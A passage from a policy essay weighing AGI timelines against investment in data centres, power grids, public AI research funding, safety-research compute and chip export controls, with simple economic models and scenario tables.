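Suppose companies build for AGI in 2028 and it arrives in 2038. The table uses rounded lifetimes and assumes each part loses value evenly over its life.

| Part | Assumed life | Value left after ten years | Its use if AI demand stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | 5 years | None | Cheap computing for the first few years |
| Building, cooling and wiring | 20 years | 50% | Other computing, perhaps after an expensive refit |
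| Gas power plant | 30 years | 67% | Other customers, if demand grows nearby |
| Transmission line | 40 years | 75% | Valuable on a busy route, nearly useless if it leads only to an empty site |

Some grid equipment lasts longer than the table assumes. About 70% of American transmission lines are at least 25 years old, and 60% of circuit breakers are over 30, according to a Columbia University review summarised in T&D World's *Columbia Study*.

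If AGI arrives in 2038 and three-quarters of an investment went into short-lived equipment, as with Microsoft's recent spending, only about an eighth of the investment's value will be left by then. The company would have to buy the chips again, perhaps twice. The first chips could still have earned back their cost by running ordinary AI, but they wouldn't have helped the company prepare for AGI.

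The public pays mostly for the power plants and lines, which keep more of their value but take longer to pay off. Suppose a utility builds a $1 billion line for a data centre that signs a 15-year contract. If the line lasts 40 years and customers pay for it evenly over that time, $625 million is still unpaid when the contract ends. Other customers owe that money unless the data centre stays, someone else needs the line or the contract includes an exit fee.

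### Is this like the fibre boom?

In the late 1990s telecom companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed. They believed claims that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling roughly once a year. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt, and a Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. WorldCom collapsed that July after an accounting fraud, and New York's state pension fund lost more than $300 million on it.

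Shareholders, lenders, equipment makers and employees paid for most of the excess. The new owners of the cables could offer cheap capacity because they didn't have to recover the cost of laying them. Google and other internet companies bought or leased unused fibre, and their users got cheaper video and online services. Fibre seems broadly to fit Carlota Perez's theory, cited by Wang and Chen, that financial excess often pays for the infrastructure of a new technology before the economy has learned to use it.

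Surplus AI chips would lose their value much faster than surplus fibre did, because chips age while idle and unlit fibre hardly does. Engineers could even send more data through old fibre by replacing the equipment at each end. The grid is therefore the part of the AI build-out that most resembles fibre. Electricity customers bear much of the risk of overbuilding it, whereas telecom investors mostly bore the losses from excess fibre themselves.

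Most of the new fibre carried no traffic for years, whereas AI companies were short of compute for much of 2026. The shortage is evidence against a glut on the same scale so far, but it is weak evidence about 2028, when much of the capacity now on order will arrive.

### Texas power prices under uncertain demand

Crosier and colleagues model the Texas electricity market from 2025 to 2031, with the price at each moment set so that total demand equals supply. At the starting price of $30 per megawatt-hour, ordinary customers use 55 gigawatts and data centres use 8. Ordinary demand grows by 3% a year and data-centre demand by an average of 6 gigawatts a year. Both groups use less as prices rise, but ordinary customers would stop buying altogether at $70, and data centres only at $150. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) also describes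 data centres as relatively insensitive to price.

If nobody built new power plants, the price would double to $60 in ten years. In the main version of the simulation, about 26 data centres open each year at random times. Their sizes follow a distribution fitted to real Texas projects, so most are small and a few are very large. Power plants also open at random times, mostly at the average rates of 2015 to 2025, and add about 5.8 gigawatts a year. Across 1,000 runs, the average price in 2031 was $33.43, with a standard deviation of $5.87, and in some runs the price ended below $30. Data centres used 27.6% of the electricity on average.

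That result is reassuring partly because, in the model, data centres keep opening and do so independently of one another, so a slow year tends to offset a fast one. Disappointment about AI would affect all of them at once. The same equations, with steady growth instead of random arrivals, give a 2031 price of about $35 if data-centre demand grows as assumed and $47 if it grows twice as fast. If demand had stopped growing in 2025 while companies kept building power plants, the price would be about $17.

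In that last case, even if ordinary demand grew by 3% a year, it would take until about 2041 to use all the new plants at $30. American electricity demand grew by 6% in total between 2019 and 2025, and at that pace many of the plants would wear out before they were needed. Demand in Texas is growing faster than in the country as a whole, but 3% a year for 16 years is still optimistic.

Who pays for the unused plants depends on the market. Texas generators compete to sell power, so a glut lowers prices, which hurts the plants' owners and helps customers. In states where a monopoly utility owns the plants, regulators usually let it recover the cost of any plant they approved, so customers would pay for the unused ones.

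In the second half of the paper, a single owner of all the region's power plants chooses how hard to work on building more. Each new plant lets the owner sell more power but lowers the price of everything it already sells, so it eventually stops investing even though data centres are still arriving. This probably exaggerates the problem, because competing companies would care less about lowering one another's prices, and the calculation ignores anything a plant earns after 2031. The worry is still reasonable, because demand growth alone doesn't guarantee enough power plants, and investors who fear a slump in AI have one more reason to hold back.

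### What it costs to build too little

An electricity shortage affects people who never use AI. PJM's July 2026 auction secured 6,831 megawatts less than its reliability standard requires. PJM says the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean blackouts, but it will operate with thinner reserves. Calvin Butler, the head of the utility Exelon, has warned of rolling blackouts as soon as 2027 in regions short of capacity. PJM's price cap saved customers $13.1 billion over two auctions, according to Utility Dive, but a cap also makes it less profitable to build the plants that would end the shortage.

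A shortage of compute means higher prices and usage limits for AI users. Companies that can't get power in the United States may also build abroad, as OpenAI and its partners are doing in Abu Dhabi. An American company may still control those chips, but the host government could cut off their power or seize them. The American public would lose the jobs and local tax revenue, though it would also avoid the electricity costs.

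If AGI comes soon, a shortage would shrink the American lead over China. If the United States had six times China's compute instead of nine, China would catch up about two months sooner, by the same rough formula that gave a lag of about 13 months for a tenfold advantage. Those two months would matter mainly if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

Governments can't wait for that to happen before they build, because a new gas turbine has a lead time of five to seven years. Brattle has estimated what unneeded energy infrastructure would cost if demand fell short of forecasts. T&D World's *Brattle, Pew Report Finds Distributed Energy Resources Could Avoid $614 Billion* reports that rooftop solar, home batteries and flexible demand could save $33 billion of that cost between 2030 and 2040, or about 40%, which implies a full cost of roughly $80 billion. Spread over ten years and the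 whole country, that is a tolerable price for avoiding a serious shortage, but it is a good reason to make the companies that ask for the capacity pay for the risk.

### Making developers pay for their own forecasts

A minimum bill requires a data-centre developer to pay for most of the capacity it reserved, even if it uses little. A long contract extends that obligation over many years, and collateral covers the payments if the developer goes bankrupt. Together, these terms shift the cost of a wrong forecast to the developer that made it. A developer that really expects AGI in 2028 should be willing to sign, while one that has requested power at five sites but plans to build at only one will probably withdraw the other four requests.

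The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six grid operators in June 2026 to justify or change their rules for large customers. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares the replies. New England's grid operator proposes exit fees and would require data centres that want guaranteed service to bring new power supplies. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in the central states, would share upgrade costs among its customers only up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. The data centre would owe the rest for up to 40 years, which addresses the problem of power lines outlasting the contracts they were built to serve.

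But FERC's authority over electricity stops at the wholesale grid, and states decide how retail customers share the bill. According to Howland (2026), in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, PJM's plan to buy extra generation will succeed only if states protect their own customers from having costs shifted onto them. WHYY's *PA electric utility agrees to limit data center costs* reports that the Pennsylvania utility PPL agreed to a separate class of rates for data centres. Seven technology companies have also signed a voluntary White House pledge to cover the costs they cause.

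Requiring data centres to bring their own power protects other customers only if the power is new. A company that buys the output of an existing plant leaves everyone else with less. Given the wait for turbines, the requirement could also amount to a ban on new data centres for several years.

Asking a data centre to use less power at peak times is often cheaper than paying for upgrades. The Cornell researchers found that cutting consumption for 22 hours a year could reduce the need for them. PJM proposes to connect data centres sooner if they can reduce their use within five minutes of an order. A data centre that failed to do so would face a 120-day suspension, and a second failure would end the service.

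### The Texas pauses

By August 2026 companies had asked to connect more than 1,800 projects to the main Texas grid, about 90% of them data centres. The requests totalled 474 gigawatts, about five times the grid's record peak demand. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres in the queue. ERCOT, the grid operator, stopped its first group study of large projects and paused approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September Abbott also halted environmental permits.

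The permits resumed in mid-November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on 10 December. In September, ERCOT had already sorted many of the requests, conditionally placing 204 projects (66.4 gigawatts) in its top tier and excluding 373 (302.2 gigawatts) from the study. A planner who had built for the whole queue would have built several times too much.

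Texas also has milder ways to shorten the queue. Most developers had to post $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July to enter the study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a one-gigawatt data centre that is $50 million, less than 1% of what Amodei thinks such a centre costs each year. The deposit would deter a speculator with no customers but wouldn't cover the cost of an abandoned transmission line. Under draft rules described in National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), a developer that withdrew would lose 80% of whatever was left of its deposit after the utility's costs were deducted. That would discourage careless requests, but it would also give a developer with second thoughts a reason to stay in the queue. A proposed standard contract would go further by charging data centres the full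 cost of their connection and a minimum bill based on the peak demand they sign up for.

Sorting the queue was useful, but ERCOT could have done it while letting finished projects switch on. A data centre that was ready in August and is still waiting in December has lost about 7% of its chips' five-year life. The pause also treats companies that would pay all their costs like those that wouldn't, and it encourages developers to build private power plants off the grid, where the developers pay nothing towards the grid's fixed costs.

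Minimum bills, collateral and exit fees make sense on any timeline. Developers can easily afford them if AGI comes soon, and they protect households from the loss if it comes late. Regulators have to set these charges near the real cost, because excessive ones would drive away data centres that could have lowered other people's bills. Briefly cutting data centres' power use at peak times is also worthwhile either way, since it lets more of them connect to the existing grid. A general pause is harder to defend, because the public would lose most from it if AGI is near, and a good contract protects customers just as well if AGI is far off. A pause is justified only where the grid can't safely serve another large customer, and only until it can.

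## Public money for larger models or for a wider range of research

Minimum bills and exit fees make data-centre developers pay if their forecasts are wrong. A government that funds AI also has to act on a forecast. If it expects larger models to lead to AGI, it can buy chips for large language models (LLMs), the leading approach. If it doubts this, it can spread the money over other AI methods, basic science, safety research and helping companies and public services adopt existing AI. Most governments would do both, so their main decision is how to divide the money.

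### What governments spend now

US federal agencies spend roughly $3.3 billion a year on non-defence AI research, less than half of 1% of what four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that, according to the White House's senior science adviser, overall federal research funding will still fall in 2027. The pledged $5 billion seems to be mainly for AI adoption, since it supports scientists who use AI.

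The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of the computer science research at American universities. The Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget by 57% for the 2026 fiscal year. Congressional negotiators instead agreed to give it $8.8 billion for all fields of science, down from $9.1 billion the year before, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. In *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), Joel Widder, a long-time advocate for the agency, argues that the NSF has lost its standing in the executive branch but that the appropriations committees never stopped defending it.

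NSF also runs public compute programmes. The National AI Research Resource gives academics access to chips, data and software, and NSF has awarded $83 million for data systems that researchers can use alongside it. NSF is also setting up regional hubs with state and local governments to extend access to more researchers and students. These programmes will not match the largest companies' computing power. Ellen Zegura, who leads NSF's computing directorate, expects the agency to be "priced out" of the most powerful systems, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. She wants researchers to have the next level of systems down, so that they can take a new idea from a first test to a large one.

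The European Union has put more emphasis on large installations. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It planned four or five, as partnerships with private companies. By comparison, the Commission has said it puts about €1 billion a year into AI through its general research and digital programmes.

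India spreads a much smaller budget more widely. In March 2024 its government approved about 10,400 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) over five years. About 44% is for compute, which start-ups and researchers can rent at subsidised prices. Most of the rest supports Indian models, applications, training and start-ups, and well under 1% is for safety.

### A simple allocation

Suppose a government divides a budget between scaling and all other research. Scaling is enough for AGI with probability p, in which case only the money spent on scaling has any value. Otherwise only the other research does. Suppose also that both lines have logarithmic returns, so that each doubling of a line's funding adds the same benefit. If s is the share for scaling, the expected benefit is, apart from a constant that depends on the size of the budget:

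p ln s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

Suppose p is the probability that scaling will succeed and s is the share of the budget spent on it. The expected benefit is highest when another dollar would be worth the same in either line of research, so that p/s = (1 − p)/(1 − s), which gives s = p. A government that is 70% sure that scaling will succeed should still spend 30% of the budget on other research.

Moderate mistakes in the split don't do much harm. At p = 70%, an even split does as much harm as losing 8% of the budget, and a 90/10 split as much as losing 14%. Under the formula, spending everything on scaling would be infinitely bad, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The actual harm would be finite, since universities and other countries would keep some of the other research going.

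The best share also depends on how quickly returns diminish:

| How benefits grow with funding | Scaling's share if p = 30% | If p = 70% | If p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fourfold funding doubles the benefit | 16% | 84% | 99% |
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Each doubling halves the distance to a ceiling | 40% | 60% | 75% |

Returns to scaling are not proportional to spending, because each further improvement takes a multiple of the previous compute. If they were proportional, and returns to other research were too, a government should put all its money on the more likely outcome. Returns to other research are harder to judge. The first grants in a neglected field may achieve a lot, but a field with few trained researchers can't use a sudden, large increase in funding well.

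### When companies already pay for scaling

A government should apply the formula to total spending, including money from other funders. If companies spend F on scaling and the government has a budget of G, the ideal total for scaling is p(F + G), so the government should contribute p(F + G) − F, or nothing if that is negative. With p = 70%, a public budget of 10 and private spending on scaling of 5, the government should put 5.5 into scaling and 4.5 into other research. If private spending on scaling exceeds 23.3, all of the public money should go to other research.

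American private spending is far beyond that point. With F at $725 billion and G at $3.3 billion, p would have to exceed 99.5% to justify spending any public money on scaling. Much of the private money pays for serving customers and for things other than AI, but even if only a tenth of it counts as scaling, p would have to exceed about 96%. Companies also fund some of the alternatives, which makes the case for publicly funding them a little weaker than the formula suggests.

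Whether Europe should spend public money on larger models depends on whether it can rely on American ones. If it can, American companies have already paid for the scaling. If Europeans fear that Washington might cut them off, they should count only what companies spend in Europe, and the case for gigafactories is stronger. But the €20 billion for gigafactories is only about 3% of one year's investment by the four American companies, and Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips. The gigafactories could make Europe less dependent on the United States for ordinary AI, but they are unlikely to put it ahead in scaling.

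Public compute can also support research other than scaling. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, in a 2017 paper, and trained their larger model on eight chips in three and a half days. The design's full value became clear only when others trained much larger versions. A public cluster therefore supports a wider range of research if a hundred groups can use it to test unusual ideas at moderate size, but it supports scaling if it is reserved for a single national LLM. India's programme funds some of both.

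### What AI researchers thought in 2025

The most quoted evidence against scaling is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). According to TechSpot, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in a physical environment). If the AGI questions attracted similar numbers, the 76% figure is based on answers from roughly 150 to 260 people, who may also have differed from those who skipped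 the topic. Academics stand to gain from wider research funding, as company researchers do from spending on scaling.

People with different views could also have given the same answer to the question. A respondent who expected AGI by 2030 from LLMs with a few new components could have answered "unlikely", and so could one who thought the whole approach was a dead end.

According to The Decoder, the report found that AI systems had trouble with long-term planning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past events. They also reasoned poorly about cause and effect and had little understanding of the physical world. Of the respondents who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist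 who contributed to the report, objected that companies were investing heavily in scaling without a comparable effort to understand how the resulting systems work.

### LeCun's case against scaling

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He had proposed an alternative in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, and later left Meta to build systems of that kind at his own company.

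An LLM learns to predict the next piece of a text. LeCun argues that more compute makes it better at this without necessarily giving it a good world model, which is a way to predict what would happen if it did one thing or another. An agent needs such a model to plan. People rarely write down what everyone knows about the physical world, such as what happens to a full cup when someone tips it, because they learned it as children by watching and acting.

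LeCun argues that training the same kind of model on video wouldn't be enough either. Much of a video is unpredictable, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, and a model that tries to predict every pixel wastes capacity on these details. His proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts an abstract description of what comes next and leaves out the unpredictable details. An agent could use those predictions to compare possible actions before choosing one.

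The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI supports part of this. It argues that a system that only reads text or watches video mostly learns which things occur together, while one that acts can test what causes what. But it also says a body isn't strictly necessary for learning causes. An LLM that runs experiments in software might therefore learn some of them too.

LeCun has also argued in talks that an LLM's errors accumulate. If each token (a word or part of a word) has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right only 37% of the time, and one of 20,000 tokens almost never. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Models that work for hours on a programming task can run the program, detect errors and fix them, so the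 formula mostly doesn't apply to them.

Another objection to scaling is that developers are running out of text to train on. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that LLMs will run out of high-quality, public, human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can generate synthetic data instead, which works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is less clear how well synthetic data can replace human text on subjects where answers are hard to check.

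### What the results of 2026 did to these arguments

Sarma and colleagues suggested in early 2026 that strong results on unfamiliar problems and long tasks would support the view that scaling is enough. Most of the evidence since then supports that view. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that memorising training data would be little help. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% on the second version. The ARC Prize Foundation then released a third version, on which humans solve every environment. The best AI score on it rose from about 0.5% in the spring to 62.7% in September, when the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. METR estimates that AI can also complete longer tasks than before.

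The AAAI respondents' doubts about planning and unfamiliar problems therefore look much weaker than they did in March 2025. Their doubts about continuous learning and the physical world have held up better, because the evidence of progress comes mainly from work done on a computer. In September 2026 the French site Alliancy reported that LeCun still considered LLMs "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

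But scaling alone did not cause this progress. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up at Anthropic, so better methods are a likely explanation. GPT-6 Astra's score on the third ARC-AGI test also rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when the foundation used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. A supporter of scaling could say that engineers had easily supplied a missing kind of memory, while a sceptic could answer that they had to supply it because the larger model hadn't developed it.

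The results of 2026 are stronger evidence that the current approach can keep improving than that more compute alone is enough. They should raise most people's estimate of p, but by less if scaling doesn't include such additions. They also show that research on methods is useful even if LLMs do lead to AGI, which is another reason not to treat it only as insurance against their failing to.

### Can slow research mature in time?

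People who expect AGI soon can reasonably object that broad research funding might produce results too late. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 will typically finish in the early 2030s, and the resulting ideas may take years more to affect working systems. Sarma and colleagues concede this problem.

The allocation formula already accounts for most of this. It assumes that other research is worthless if scaling succeeds. The remaining 30% is for the case in which scaling fails. AGI will probably take longer in that case, so slow programmes have more time.

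The objection is stronger if AI can do the research itself. LLMs might not become AGI just by getting larger, but they might become good enough at AI research to find the missing method before a human programme does. According to Sarma and colleagues, some sceptics doubt this too, because they think current systems can't make the conceptual leaps needed to invent their successors. The speed-up at Anthropic doesn't settle the question, because METR's evidence is mainly about well-specified tasks.

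Let r be the probability that other research produces something useful before AI overtakes it, given that scaling alone fails. The best share for scaling then rises from p to p/(p + (1 − p)r). With p = 70%, it is 82% if r is one half and 92% if r is one fifth. Given what companies already spend, American public money should go to scaling only when the best share passes a threshold of at least 96%, and both figures are below that. Expecting AGI soon is therefore a reason to prefer quick projects over slow ones, but a weak reason for a government to pay for larger LLMs.

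Many alternatives to building larger LLMs also need a lot of compute. A world model that learns from video may need as many chips as an LLM, and safety researchers have to study large models because small ones may not have the same faults. Cutting public spending on compute to pay for more research grants could leave researchers with ideas they can't test.

Sarma and colleagues want governments to fund research, talent and infrastructure continuously, whatever they believe about AGI timelines. Developing research programmes and training people both take years. A government that stops funding whenever forecasts move earlier and resumes when they move later spends money rebuilding teams it has just broken up. For example, Congress rejected most of the proposed cut to the NSF's budget, but the agency had lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop, and restoring a budget doesn't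 bring experienced staff back. This is a good argument for stable funding, but it doesn't settle how a government should divide the money.

Adoption can bring benefits much sooner than basic research. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that past technological revolutions favoured the countries that spread a new technology through their economies, which were not always those that invented it. Spreading AI requires people to learn its limits as well as buy it. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants with GPT-4 completed more tasks, and did them better, than those without it when the tasks were within the model's abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them. Public money could help people learn these limits, especially in schools, hospitals and small companies that can't easily test AI themselves.

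### Compute for safety research

Safety research should have its own share of funding, because knowing how to control very capable AI is most valuable if scaling succeeds, especially if it succeeds soon. The simple allocation instead treats everything except scaling as insurance against scaling's failure. A government that raises its estimate of p should usually raise the safety share too.

Gan estimates what a larger share might achieve inside an AI company. Gan's model covers the 18 months between AI becoming able to replace the company's programmers and AI outperforming top experts at virtually everything. At first the company uses 50% of its compute to make its AI models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. In this case, Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control over AI, based on an example by the AI Futures Project.

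Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies all later danger by e^(−S). If s is the share of compute for safety, S grows each month by:

0.086 × (½ + ½ √(s/5%))

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying models the company has already released. The other half has diminishing returns to added compute. Raising the share of compute used for safety from 5% to 14.8% nearly triples the compute for safety but speeds up learning by only 36%.

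Gan then considers the alternatives below, in which customers give up some of their compute. In each, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received over the 18 months, and the company's models improve as fast as before.

| Policy | Share of compute for safety | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 75% |
| Constant higher share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
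| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% |

Spending early works better because the knowledge gained reduces all later danger, and because customers lose less while the models are still relatively weak. If the initial probability is 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-stage policy reduces it to about 14%.

It may be better to take the compute from capability research. This delays more capable AI models and gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for the improvements. In the main version of the model, some of the compute should come from capability research if that research uses more than about 64% of the company's total. At most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to paying customers. By this test, Anthropic should slow its capability work to free compute for more safety research.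 But the other 73% includes free users, so research's share could be below 64%.

These results depend heavily on how productive safety research is. Gan chose the figure of 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a reduction that is again the AI Futures Project's judgement. The figure implies that a year of safety work at the ordinary 5% share removes almost two-thirds of all later danger, but nobody has measured an effect like this. The model also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months and that safety researchers lack only compute. If good ideas or trained people are scarcer than compute, tripling researchers' compute would achieve less. The conclusion that safety compute should come early seems more reliable than any of the percentages.

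Current shares are low by comparison. Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026, according to a company figure cited by Gan. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence over the next four years. Researchers led by Yoshua Bengio have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

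Governments couldn't easily pay for such increases. At Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, 14.8% of its compute would cost about $2.6 billion a year, most of what the US government spends on all non-defence AI research. Requiring companies to reserve a minimum share for safety research would secure far more compute than grants could, though regulators would have to stop them from labelling capability research as safety research. Public money could do more by training safety researchers and paying independent ones, who can check the companies' work and publish results that a company might prefer to keep private.

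## Policies designed for more than one timeline

Steady research funding is useful no matter when AGI arrives. Most other measures help on some timelines and do harm on others, and a government that waits for forecasters to agree may act too late. It can instead assess how each measure would turn out in several futures and how hard it would be to undo. There are two methods from early 2026 for doing this systematically.

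### Eight possible worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Sullivan and Feldman derive eight possible worlds from three questions, each with two answers. Will AI accelerate towards superintelligence or reach a long plateau? Will rivals find it easy or hard to copy breakthroughs? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or does it plan to imitate what others build?

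| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Get there first and guard the lead |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage a lead that worries other countries |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build defences against AI that spreads quickly |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Make good use of a short lead |
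| Five | Plateau | Hard | Racing | Sustain research and get AI into wide use |
| Six | Plateau | Hard | Not racing | Make AI safe and share its gains |
| Seven | Plateau | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems before Chinese ones |
| Eight | Plateau | Easy | Not racing | Make American systems the global default |

Their advice on chip controls differs even among the four worlds in which China is racing. In World One, they would tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain as far as the government can enforce them, because whoever gets ahead may stay ahead. In World Five, controls still help to slow China, but they mustn't stop American companies from selling AI abroad. In World Seven, controls bring less benefit and could backfire, because China would copy American technology anyway and the contest would be over whose systems other countries use.

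In World Three, the effect of export controls depends on how China catches up. Controls on American chips would be essentially useless if China had good chips of its own, but they would still delay it somewhat if it relied on copying models or stealing methods.

At present, copying American models seems to help Chinese labs more than Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese labs rent abroad. That should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months, but copying through distillation cuts that lead by about half. Huawei can't meet demand even within China. So chip controls probably still have some use, even though Chinese companies have stayed fairly close behind.

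To use the matrix, a government picks the world it thinks most likely as its base case and checks whether each proposed policy makes sense there. It then looks at the worlds in which the United States would be most exposed, such as World One, and adds measures to prevent or soften the worst outcomes. It should prefer policies that work in several worlds or that it can reverse. A government whose base case was World Seven might allow sales of older chips, but withhold the newest ones and keep a stricter rule ready in case World One looked more likely. Sullivan and Feldman want such a plan for every world, and want intelligence agencies to watch for signs that the answers to the three questions are changing.

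The base case deserves less weight than its name suggests. A planner who is 70% sure of each of the three answers, and treats them as independent, should give the resulting world only a 34% chance. But the answers are not independent, because China is more likely to race if Beijing thinks superintelligence is near, and American controls make catching up harder. For a major decision, it seems better to estimate the policy's payoff in all eight worlds and weight each by its probability.

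The matrix also has no dates. Superintelligence in 2028 or in 2040 could belong to the same world, yet new controls on chipmaking machines would come too late for the first and have plenty of time to take effect before the second. A government could fill in the matrix twice, once for the next five years and once for the ten after that.

### Sorting policies and choosing triggers

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on a timeline. A robust policy works acceptably well whether AGI comes soon, late or by another technical route. Their examples are technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for talking to other countries. A timeline-contingent policy is worthwhile only if AGI arrives within a certain period. The case for strict safety requirements in the near future depends on short timelines, while the case for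 waiting to see what happens to jobs depends on longer ones. Governments that adopt such policies should say which timeline they assume and check that assumption as evidence comes in.

They would also tie security measures to evidence of AI capability, and help for workers to evidence of economic effects. But the government has to prepare these responses in advance. It can take years to pass the laws and find the money for better unemployment insurance or large retraining programmes. Export controls are quicker to change, but BIS would still need to work out what a stricter rule should contain before it had a reason to issue one.

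Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans based on long timelines if AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. They advise against "trip wires" that would set off a particular response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about what it means when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances at the time.

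Their own examples show how hard it is. METR's latest estimate is that AI can handle tasks of at least 16 hours, or two working days. Redwood Research says AI manages tasks 20 times longer when the results are easy to check. If that is right, the figure for such tasks is 320 hours, or eight working weeks, and AI has already met the first condition. But Redwood's estimate for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies would be only five to eight hours. The evidence for the second condition is Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research. It is debatable whether work that an AI leads under human supervision counts as substantially automated, and Anthropic, which makes the measurement, has an interest in the answer.

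An automatic trigger is therefore a poor basis for a decision as large as ending all chip sales to China. It could work for small steps that are easy to reverse, such as reviewing new licence applications more closely.

### Which mistakes last longest

The table applies both methods to five measures. The judgements are rough, and they draw on the delays and costs described in earlier sections.

| Measure | If AGI comes soon | If AGI comes late | How reversible it is | Evidence that should change it |
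|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling chips to China | China runs more AI within a year and trains better models after one to two | American suppliers keep some customers, if Beijing lets them | Low for chips already in China; a refused sale can go ahead later at some cost | Deliveries, Chinese chip production, dangerous abilities in new models |
| Controls on chipmaking machines | New controls do little before about 2031 | Controls have time to hold back Chinese factories | Easy to lift on paper, but foreign customers may have found other suppliers | Output of Chinese factories, quality of Chinese machines |
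| Grid investment | Helps only if work began years earlier | Useful if other demand grows nearby | High before construction, low afterwards | Signed contracts with collateral, measured peak demand |
| Loan guarantees for data centres | Bring forward some projects that private lenders refuse | Taxpayers may pay for stranded assets | Very low once signed, though the government can stop issuing new ones | Borrowers' revenue, use of existing chips, rental prices |
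| Research funding | Only quick projects finish in time | Slow programmes can pay off | Easy to cut, slow to rebuild | Research results and shortages of trained people |

The United States can't recall a chip that has reached China, but it can refuse a sale this year and approve it next year. That's a good reason to refuse when the arguments are evenly balanced. The reason is weaker for sales to third countries, because the November 2026 rule gives the United States some power over chips already installed there that it lacks over chips in China.

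Delaying approval of chip sales also costs Nvidia revenue. Its licensed sales of Hopper chips to China were $2.4 billion in the October quarter, so a year of refusals at that rate would cost it about $10 billion. Some customers might never return, since Beijing kept steering companies towards domestic chips even after Washington lifted its H20 ban.

How long each mistake lasts also matters. An H200 sold in 2026 will be worth little by 2031, so the harm from selling it wears off. Refusing the sale could give Huawei customers and software experience that it keeps for much longer. If AGI arrives in 2028, the H200 will still be in use and Huawei will have had little time to benefit from a refusal. By 2038, the chip will be scrap, while Huawei's gains may be permanent. Refusing when in doubt is therefore good advice for the next few years, but the case for a ban meant to last until the late 2030s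 is weaker.

Loan guarantees for AI data centres look like the worst of the five policies. They most help projects that private lenders consider too risky, and the government can't withdraw them if its forecast changes. A guarantee also gives the government a financial reason to oppose any slowdown in AI, because it would have to pay if the slowdown bankrupted the borrower. Lending for a power plant that other customers could use carries much less of this risk.

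### Capping chip exports by volume

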